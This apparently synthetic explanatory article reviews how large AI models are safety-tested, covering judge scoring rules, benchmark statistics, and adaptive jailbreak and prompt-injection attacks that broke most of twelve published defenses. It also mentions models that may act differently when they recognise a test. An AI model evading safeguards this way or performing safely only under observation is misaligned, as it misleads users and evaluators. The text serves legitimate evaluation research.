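# Building comprehensive and dynamic safety evaluations for large AI models

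## What the survey asks for and how safety tests work

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully, or helps someone do harm, under stated conditions. Most of the models tested are large models, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and AI agents, which developers train on huge collections of data and offer for many uses. Ordinary evaluation measures how accurate, fluent or capable a model is. For safety evaluation, *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds questions about toxicity, bias, truthfulness and how well the model resists manipulation.

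Most safety evaluations resemble a written exam. Researchers send the model a list of requests it should refuse, then score its responses. They reuse the same list for successive generations of models, while the models, the attacks on them and their uses keep changing.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, put this mismatch among the open problems of the field. Their survey has 48 authors, ten of them at Fudan University in China at the head of the list, and it covers six types of model:

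- vision foundation models, which analyze images
- language models
- vision-language pre-training models, which learn to match pictures with text
- vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text
- diffusion models, which generate images and video
- agents, which use a large model to take actions through tools such as a web browser

An early version of the survey covered 390 technical papers, and a later one covers 574. About 60 percent of the 574 papers deal with attacks and 40 percent with defenses, an imbalance that Ma and colleagues call concerning. Because so much of the research is about attacks, many papers report attack success rates, and the survey's remarks on evaluation start with that metric.

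### The survey's complaints about evaluation

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result, as scored by a stated rule. Ma and colleagues accept it as a count but object that it leaves out how severe the harm was, how the model performs against other types of attack, whether it recovers after a malicious input, and what the real-world consequences of the failure would be. An attack might subtly change a model's decisions without any visible malfunction, so it would not be counted as a success even though the consequences could be serious. They ask for graded metrics at several levels, but the chapter gives no formula for one.

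Ma and colleagues next criticize static benchmarks, which are fixed and usually public sets of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule. Model developers and attackers have long had access to these sets, so a model can score well on them without being robust elsewhere. Ma and colleagues say this creates a false sense of safety. They suggest benchmarks that evolve, and cite Chatbot Arena, a public platform that ranks models by user votes and adds new models as they appear. Chatbot Arena is a precedent for keeping a test current, but less of a precedent for testing safety, because the votes record which answer people preferred.

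Their other, more concrete suggestion is that benchmark makers publish only "seeds", meaning the structure of the dataset, and a procedure for generating test cases. Each tester would then generate fresh prompts. A developer could still run the same procedure and train on the output, but the model would have to learn to handle a whole family of requests. That is much closer to what the test is meant to measure than memorizing the few hundred sentences in a static benchmark.

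Plainly worded harmful requests are also a fairly weak test. People who want harmful output rephrase, disguise and persist, so Ma and colleagues want evaluation under attack to be standard. Red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a system fail. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, turn the model against its user's intent. Older research on adversarial attacks, much of it about fooling image classifiers, limited the attacker to changes too small for a human to notice. *Safety at Scale* points out that jailbreaks have no such limit. An attacker can write anything, so no fixed list of prompts can represent every possible attack. The survey proposes a two-player game in which an attacking program, trained by reinforcement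 learning (trial and error with rewards), probes the target for new weaknesses.

The remaining difficulty is scoring. Each picture given to an image classifier has a right answer, but a chatbot produces free text that someone has to judge as harmful or not. Scoring this text perfectly would require a perfect jailbreak detector, which nobody has. Ma and colleagues suggest restricting the output to a finite set of actions, as some agent tests do. This helps when the harm is an action, such as deleting a file, but much less when the harm is the information itself.

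Agents make safety evaluation harder. In an agent built on a jailbreak-prone language model and an easily fooled vision model, one failure can cause others. An agent that keeps learning after release may also develop weaknesses it didn't have when it was tested.

The survey ends with requests to particular groups. It asks companies to offer a dedicated safety API, a separate access point through which outside researchers can test a commercial model without disturbing the ordinary service. A result from July 2026 shows why this would be useful. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before either model processed it. The scores are fair for the filtered products but provide no information about the models themselves. Ma and colleagues leave open whether a safety API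 would switch such filters off. To help researchers test the models themselves, it would have to do so, or at least report which layer blocked each prompt.

They also want open-source testing platforms, and international alliances that coordinate safety assessments and develop universal benchmarks reflecting "diverse regional needs". Making a benchmark universal conflicts with reflecting regional needs. For example, *AIR-BENCH Live*, which takes its risk categories from laws and policies, has a category for disrupting social order labelled "China-unique", which a shared benchmark would have to include or omit. Governments have since taken up part of this agenda. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on system evaluations and on secure infrastructure for running them.

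### One static test from start to finish

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a reading assistant and forbids it to give away endings. The risk category is "spoilers". The test set has five prompts, each asking who committed the murder in a different novel and how the detective proves it. The assistant responds as follows:

- To two of the prompts it refuses.
- To another it replies with a cheerful paragraph about how much fun mysteries are, and gives nothing away.
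- To another it hints, plausibly but vaguely, that the killer had a key to the library.
- To the last it names the killer, the motive and the proof.

The responses then go to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses according to written instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published a widely used rule for this:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

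"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge separately rates the response from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and each rating is rescaled to a 0 to 1 range. Both refusals score 0. The cheerful paragraph gets the lowest rating on both, so it also scores 0. Say the hint gets 2 for how specific it is and 4 for how convincing it is. These rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, and the hint scores 0.5. The full answer scores 1. The average over the five prompts is 0.30.

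Other rules give other results for the very same responses.

| Scoring rule | Two refusals | Cheerful paragraph | Vague hint | Full answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every non-refusal counts as harm | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| StrongREJECT formula | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Only a complete answer counts | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Many studies instead report a safe rate, the share of responses scored as safe. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), a study of vision-language models, defines its safety rate as one minus the attack success rate, so any error the judge makes also affects the safety rate. The reading assistant's safe rate is 40 percent under the rule in the top row and 80 percent under the rule in the bottom row.

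Early jailbreak studies often used the method in the top row, counting an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. To test this method, Souly and colleagues ran 17 jailbreak methods against four models, had five people rate how far each response had been jailbroken, and compared 1,361 of these human scores with the scores of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.484 too high on average, and its ranking of the 17 methods correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.39. Souly and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but produces something useless. The StrongREJECT judge was off by only 0.012, but its own designers ran the comparison.

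*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides an outside check of six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. One set excludes explicit refusals, and humans labeled 73 of its 330 responses (22 percent) as successful jailbreaks. A judge that counted every non-refusal as harmful would report 100 percent. Judges built on language models do far better, but their accuracy still varies considerably. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7 percent on this set, meaning that humans had labeled more than a third of its reported successes as failures. JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best on both sets, and StrongREJECT came second. One dataset comes from the JADES project and the other from a rival judge's project, so JADES's lead on the rival's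 data is more persuasive.

### Coverage and change are different demands

Calls for better evaluation, including the survey's, tend to ask for tests that are both comprehensive and dynamic, though a test can easily be one without the other. A comprehensive evaluation covers many harms, modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text and images), languages and types of attack. In a dynamic evaluation, someone updates the prompts or risk categories over time to keep up with change.

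*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) covers 314 specific risks, drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and grouped into 45 categories. For 21 of those categories, at most one earlier benchmark had studied the risk. AIR-Bench's list of harms was about as complete as anyone had managed, but its prompts and categories stayed as they were in 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own documentation lists this as a limitation. The prompts were also only in English, and each exchange lasted a single turn, so a model that refuses once and gives in on the third request would pass.

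*AIR-BENCH Live*, its successor, has the opposite profile in some respects. A program crawls 16 sources of legislation and AI policy, picks out clauses that describe a testable harm, and either files each one under an existing risk or proposes a new one. The first round raised the number of risks from 314 to 335, with additions such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and autonomous cyberattacks. Language models then rewrite the old prompts and write new ones, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. So the benchmark is dynamic, and broad in harms. It is also text-only, and it uses exactly one jailbreak technique, a preamble that appeals to authority. Nobody could learn from it how a model handles a harmful request hidden in a picture. (A 2026 report on multimodal safety by Ma, the survey's lead author, is aimed at that sort of gap.)

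An old prompt that every model now refuses does nothing to rank them, as *SSP-Bench* (2026) points out, so there is reason to replace it. But once the prompts have changed, a lower score may mean a worse model or a harder test. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* tried a milder option on existing vision-language benchmarks, replacing only the worst 20 or 50 percent of the items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, treats dynamic testing as a partial remedy that needs upkeep and is harder to standardize. Keeping the new items private, for instance, prevents leaks but also prevents outsiders from auditing the test. The survey recommends combining stable items for comparison over time with fresh hidden ones, dated releases and periodic checks by humans. That seems more workable than a benchmark that changes completely with each edition.

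### A renewed test is not an adaptive one

Dynamic evaluation also differs from an adaptive attack, which someone revises in response to how the tested model or defense reacts. For example, a tester asks the reading assistant for a novel's ending and gets a refusal that mentions spoilers. The tester then claims to belong to a book club that has already finished the novel, gets half an answer, and asks the assistant to correct a summary with a deliberate mistake in it. Each request depends on the assistant's previous response. A benchmark with new spoiler prompts on the first of each month is dynamic but not adaptive. Similarly, the prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* change with the law and with the models that write them, but never in response to a tested model's answers.

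*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and constructs ways of altering harmful requests. The attack is direct if that system is the one under test, and a transfer attack if it is a different model. An adaptive attack has to be direct, because it needs the target's own responses. A direct attack need not be adaptive, since someone can build prompts against the target, save them and never revise them. The saved prompts are then a static benchmark for the next model, even if the attacker tailored them to the last one.

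A safety test can also adapt its attacks while the list of harms it covers stays the same. For example, a red team may use the same 50 forbidden requests every year but reword them to attack each new model.

Adaptive testing makes models harder to compare. *AIR-BENCH Live* put 14 models through the same procedure, with two prompts for each risk in each of four languages, 2,680 in all, which gives readers at least a common basis for comparing the scores. An adaptive attacker sends different prompts to each model, and its success rate depends on how many attempts it gets, what it can see and how skilled it is. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they validly measure comparable quantities, under a stated set of goals, conditions and criteria for success. A fixed list of prompts meets part of this requirement automatically, but evaluators who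 use an adaptive attacker have to specify the attacker as well as the test.

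## What statistical studies show about fixed benchmarks

AdvBench is a widely used static benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Harmless responses to all of them are some evidence that a model is safe, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur argues that a result supports conclusions about real use only if the test has enough trials, its prompts represent real use, and the result generalizes beyond the tested wording. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company, but readers can check the algebra by hand.

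### Enough trials

The calculation compares two hypotheses. If the model poses an elevated risk, it responds harmfully to a share p of prompts. If the risk is acceptable, the share is only rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. (Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the acceptable model does harm half as often.) The chance of a harmless response is then 1 − p for the riskier model and 1 − rp for the safer one. The chance of n harmless responses in a row is that number to the power n. By Bayes' rule, n harmless responses multiply the odds of elevated risk by the ratio of the two:

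[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

With 520 prompts and p = 1 percent, this comes to about 0.07. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give elevated risk a probability of about 7 percent. With p = 0.1 percent, it comes to 0.77, and the same person would lower that probability only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. A clean result is weaker evidence against elevated risk when the harm is rarer, because even the riskier model would often complete the test without a failure.

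Kaur calls this last outcome false certification. Its probability is (1 − p)^n.

| Harm rate p of the riskier model | Factor on the odds after 520 clean responses | Chance that the riskier model gives 520 clean responses | Prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

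The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for the harms in the top row of the table but too few for those in the other rows.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result can shift belief on a given prompt budget. When p is small, the factor above is close to e^(−np(1 − r)), so cutting the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value takes roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] prompts. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. The true rate at which models help with biological or chemical weapons is largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that it is this low. If it is, developers will need evidence beyond a longer list of prompts.

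The meaning of a single harmful response also depends on p. At p = 0.1 percent, one harmful response in 520 multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a clean result would provide. At p = 1 percent, the same result favors the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would be expected to produce about five harmful responses.

Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Using only AdvBench's prompts, the chance is about 23 percent.

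All of this assumes that the prompts are independent trials, which doesn't fit AdvBench well. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45 percent of AdvBench's prompts are near-duplicates. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11 percent are unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of school math problems. A model that refuses one near-duplicate will probably refuse the others too. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between responses within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 274 independent prompts, which is below the 299 in the table's first row.

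Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a related problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which users would want to know because they receive individual responses.

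### Which prompts and attacks carry information

A harm rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Kaur therefore extends the calculation to any attack procedure by replacing p and rp with the procedure's success rates against unsafe and safe models. For example, a red-teaming campaign might succeed 90 percent of the time against unsafe models and 10 percent of the time against safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value (0.1 / 0.9). At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to lower the odds as much. If the campaign instead succeeds 90 percent of the time against both, the factor is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so a failure does not change the odds.

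These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a model known to be capable of the harm in question. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The success rate against safe models is even harder to estimate. Testers therefore can't tell from an attack success rate alone whether an attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. The unit of counting also matters, because a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, amount to one trial.

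Individual prompts also differ in how well they separate models. Item response theory, a statistical method from human exams, estimates this from the pattern of passes and failures. The largest application to safety tests so far is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They ran up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks and fitted this formula to each benchmark:

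probability of a safe response = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. "Safe" means whatever the benchmark rewards, which is sometimes a truthful answer or a helpful reply to a harmless request. For a prompt with b = 0 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 passes 88 percent of the time and a model with θ = −1 passes 12 percent. If a is only 0.2, the figures are 55 and 45 percent, so the prompt hardly distinguishes the two models.

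With these estimates, a computer can choose prompts for each model during the test. It picks a discriminating prompt that the model has a roughly even chance of passing, updates its estimate of θ, and picks again. About ten prompts chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18 to 34 percent lower than with ten random prompts, and the test used 97 to 99 percent fewer prompts than the full benchmarks.

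Short tests work partly because the benchmarks contain redundant prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) came close to the full *AIR-Bench 2024* ranking of models with six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694. By about 50 prompts, random selection did nearly as well as adaptive selection. On HarmBench, random selection was as good as adaptive selection from the start.

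Benchmarks also repeat one another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind the scores of the 134 models with complete data, and found that three explain 77 percent of the variation:

- refusal strictness, on which HarmBench and SORRY-Bench sit at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other
- truthfulness, which TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer measure
- contextual harm, which AdvBench and a health benchmark measure

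A model can therefore do better on several of these benchmarks by refusing more, which would raise its average over the eight. A single benchmark can also measure more than one thing. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, found that scores on the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak track safety, while scores on its harmless prompts track general reasoning.

I would not lean hard on the third factor.

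Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health benchmark rely on matching set phrases for scoring, so their agreement may partly reflect the scoring method. The statistics also don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. Human exams have thousands of test-takers, while this study had at most 192, including 36 from one developer, Alibaba.

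Because of this overlap, running more benchmarks may add little coverage. But a short test that reproduces a long test's ranking doesn't cover the same harms. Six prompts can cover at most six of the 314 risks in *AIR-Bench 2024*. The method also ignores prompts to which all models respond alike. If every model helped with a particular crime, that would be an important safety finding, but it wouldn't affect the ranking.

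A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 benchmarks, mostly of capability, with the gap that chance could produce. It rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Keeping a benchmark private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 were private. The count of 29 depends on how much weight the study's saturation index gives to test size, but changing that weight has little effect on how the benchmarks rank by saturation.

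Some safety benchmarks are in a similar state. On Anthropic's set of red-teaming prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Those scores ranged from about 0.957 to 0.999, or from about 43 unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts to one. Reporting only that a model scored above 0.95 would hide this difference.

### Errors in scoring

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. If a judge misses half of all harmful responses, it detects harm at half the true rate, and a tester needs about twice as many prompts for the same assurance.

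Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues had already identified small datasets and inconsistent judges as problems in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). Common jailbreak datasets had only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent, so many reported differences between methods could be due to chance. They also ran two popular judges on more than five million responses, and the resulting attack success rates differed between judges by up to 25 percent for particular attacks. One attack's success rate on one model ranged from 71 to 85 percent with small changes in setup, all of which a careful researcher might choose.

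*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a group that overlaps with the earlier one, measured the judge problem more directly, and it looks worse. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks, all of which a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Humans agreed on 1,437, or 22 percent. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing. These were hard cases by design, because the sample excluded responses that the first judge had passed as safe, so the figures don't apply to ordinary refusals. They do matter for attacks that make thousands of attempts, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses would produce about 100 false successes in 10,000 attempts. One such attack ranked strongest in a comparison but weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

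The group also released a set of 41 requests that judges score more reliably, with an average accuracy of 70 percent, though the error rate is still high for a measuring instrument. Researchers have been slower to adopt the statistical advice. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Test prompts that represent real use

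A perfect score on a large, accurately graded test applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because the real queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers. Testing whether they do would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

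*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used item response theory on 61 model configurations in 10 languages to separate a model's general safety from the difficulty of the language and the prompt. Models are less safe outside English, so a good score on English prompts doesn't mean the model is equally safe for users who write in other languages.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 170 test only known risks. The review suggests multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how often real users make such requests. This would better estimate everyday exposure, but it would give very little weight to rare requests with catastrophic consequences, so severity would need a separate measure.

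### Results that generalize beyond the tested wording

A model may refuse a harmful request because of its wording rather than its intent. Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labeling company Labelbox, rewrote benchmark requests to remove alarming language while trying to keep the harmful intent. Across ten models, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from about 4 percent to about 88 percent. A language model judged the responses, so some of the rise may be scoring error, but scoring error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

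Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can produce the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The most accurate one overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of new ones. Another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. There were just 145 new prompts, and they may have been harder because many used business or research settings that the public ones lacked. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen one, though these two tests may also contain different kinds of attack.

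A cleaner check for memorization is to hide one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording, so a model that gets it right has probably seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden answer much more often on older benchmarks than on newly generated ones. Those benchmarks test knowledge of subjects such as finance. Most safety benchmarks have no answer options to hide, so the check doesn't directly apply to them.

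### The case for fixed benchmarks

Kaur thinks that calling safety benchmarks nearly worthless is an overcorrection, and the arithmetic supports this for common harms. If the riskier model would do harm 1 percent of the time, 458 independent clean responses cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold. Such a test takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it.

Small fixed sets also make research faster. Beyer and colleagues concede that attacks can require hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and that 50 prompts were enough to demonstrate one very successful attack. Precision matters less when the effect is that large. Because every model gets the same prompts, developers can rerun the test after each change to check whether it made a model worse. If a model fails plainly worded requests, developers have little need to hire a skilled attacker to find out whether it is unsafe.

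Passing is weaker evidence, since defenses have passed static tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Developers could at least state what they can conclude from a pass. For example, if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. This calculation requires only the number of harmful responses and the number of trials, but in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both exact numbers.

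## Experiments with adapting attackers and renewed test prompts

Developers of a new defense against jailbreaks or prompt injections often test it on attacks that other researchers have published, and report an attack success rate near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses with methods they adapted to each one. Most of the 12 had near-zero rates in their developers' own tests, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them.

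### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four families of attack. In the three automated families, a program proposes attack prompts, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that improve the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. Search methods keep the most promising prompts and vary them. For the fourth family, human attacks, the team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

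Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to protect agents from prompt injection by changing the text the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the built-in static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. Contest participants found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

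Other kinds of defense did little better. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90 percent of them, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags any action that occurs in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

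Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The result depends heavily on effort. For example, an attack that works on 3 percent of independent tries has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The attackers who faced the detectors also saw each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not.

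Readers also can't rank the defenses by these figures. The team kept the test that each defense's developers had used and picked the attack most likely to work, so PIGuard's 71 percent doesn't show that it is safer than Meta SecAlign. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out a common worry about such high rates, that the search had only found ways to fool the judge model.

The study is strong evidence that a low score on static attacks does little to show that a defense will stop a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence about everyday risk, and the team considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

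### Seven models in text, vision and image generation

Those experiments were about defenses. Ma, who also led *Safety at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven whole models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. They tested the five models that answer in text both with and without pictures in the input. The figures are safe rates in percent.

| Model | Text, benchmarks | Text, under attack | Vision-language, benchmarks | Vision-language, under attack |
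|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.59 | 54.26 | 92.14 | 97.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.06 | 41.17 | 82.53 | 75.44 |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.09 | 31.43 | 72.04 | 58.68 |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.19 | 33.42 | 83.32 | 78.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 66.60 | 46.39 | 67.97 | 68.34 |

In the text tests, the team applied 30 published jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests, and every model did much worse under attack. Fixed templates had limited success, while methods that revise the attack over several turns worked consistently. The average over all 30 methods therefore depends on which ones are included, and adding ten more fixed templates would probably have made every model look safer.

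For three of the five text benchmarks, the team used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts and then sampled 100 of the rest. This makes those benchmarks harder than the published versions, so the table may understate how far scores fall under attack. The filtering may also be unfair to Qwen3-VL, since a model from the same family determined which prompts counted as hard. Qwen3-VL tied for first place on both unfiltered benchmarks but scored only 45 percent on a filtered test of social bias.

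With 100 prompts, a score of 79 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 86 percent, so small gaps between models on these tests may be sampling error, but a fall of 37 or 51 points is far too big to be.

The accuracy of the judge, a moderation model called Qwen3Guard, is a bigger worry. It labeled 80.76 percent of GPT-5.2's responses under attack as refusals but only 54.26 percent as safe, so at least 26.5 percent were labeled both refusals and unsafe. Those labels could be correct, because some models refuse and then supply the harmful content anyway. But if some of the "unsafe" labels were mistakes, GPT-5.2 was safer than its score indicates.

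Ma and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 attacks on 6 of the 100 requests, and no other model did better. They used each attack's original judge for this count. Some of those judges only check for refusal phrases, and Souly and colleagues found that this method badly overstates how often attacks succeed.

In the vision-language tests, by contrast, GPT-5.2 scored about five points higher under attack than on the benchmarks, and Grok 4.1 Fast also scored slightly higher. Ma and colleagues write in their summary that all models degraded substantially in both settings, but their table contradicts this for two of the five models.

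The two vision-language columns contain different harmful requests, so comparing them doesn't show how an attack changes the response to the same request. The team also used fixed public datasets of attacks, one of them from 2023. They left out attacks that query the model and adapt, because making adversarial images that way is slow and unstable. They expect GPT-5.2 to withstand those attacks too, which seems optimistic given its text results.

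For image generation, the safe rate fell from 60.00 percent on a benchmark to 54.00 percent under attack for Google's Nano Banana Pro, and from 47.94 to 19.67 percent for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Most of this drop comes from how the rates are defined. The team defines the benchmark rate to include refusals, but under attack it counts only safe images. If refusals counted in both, the rates under attack would be about 72 and 62 percent, higher than on the benchmark.

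Comparing the two attacks the team used on the image models is more informative, because the definitions and the judge stayed the same. On hate imagery, Seedream 4.5 produced harmful pictures for 23 percent of the older attack's prompts and 84 percent of the newer one's.

### Whether a result holds for the next version

At least four of the seven models in the January report are now out of date. A later study used GPT-6 Astra Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 as judges, all from newer generations than the report's models from the same families. Developers may fix the problems testers find, but the old results don't guarantee that newer models are at least as safe.

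In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods. One was a tree search, which revises its prompts based on the model's responses. The other rewrote each request once in persuasive terms, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the response as harmful.

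| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so the direction of the change from Fable 5 is more certain than the size. Part of the gap also comes from Fable 5.1 responding to more of the attempts, 76.4 percent compared with 56.1 percent for Fable 5. Among attempts that got a response, tree search had fairly similar success rates, 9.7 percent against Fable 5 and 12.1 percent against Fable 5.1. The persuasive rewrite still succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1, at 9.5 percent compared with 0.7 percent against Fable 5.

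Although the new version was worse in other respects, its failure rate on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17 to 5.49 percent. A developer who retested only that category would have concluded that the model had improved.

Franco also tried static disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a stock role-play, about 47,000 times each against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They worked at most 0.2 percent of the time, so both models would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark of old disguises. But the persuasive rewrite, which also isn't adaptive, exposed the largest change between versions. Fresh prompts can therefore reveal some weaknesses without an adaptive attacker.

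### Two ways of renewing the prompts

*AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) automates the whole process of renewing test prompts, with optional human checks. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, does most of the work.

1. **Collect new rules.** A program crawls government sources, and GPT-5.4-mini extracts policy clauses. A keyword filter and a second AI check discard clauses that name no testable harm, and a person reviews the rest.
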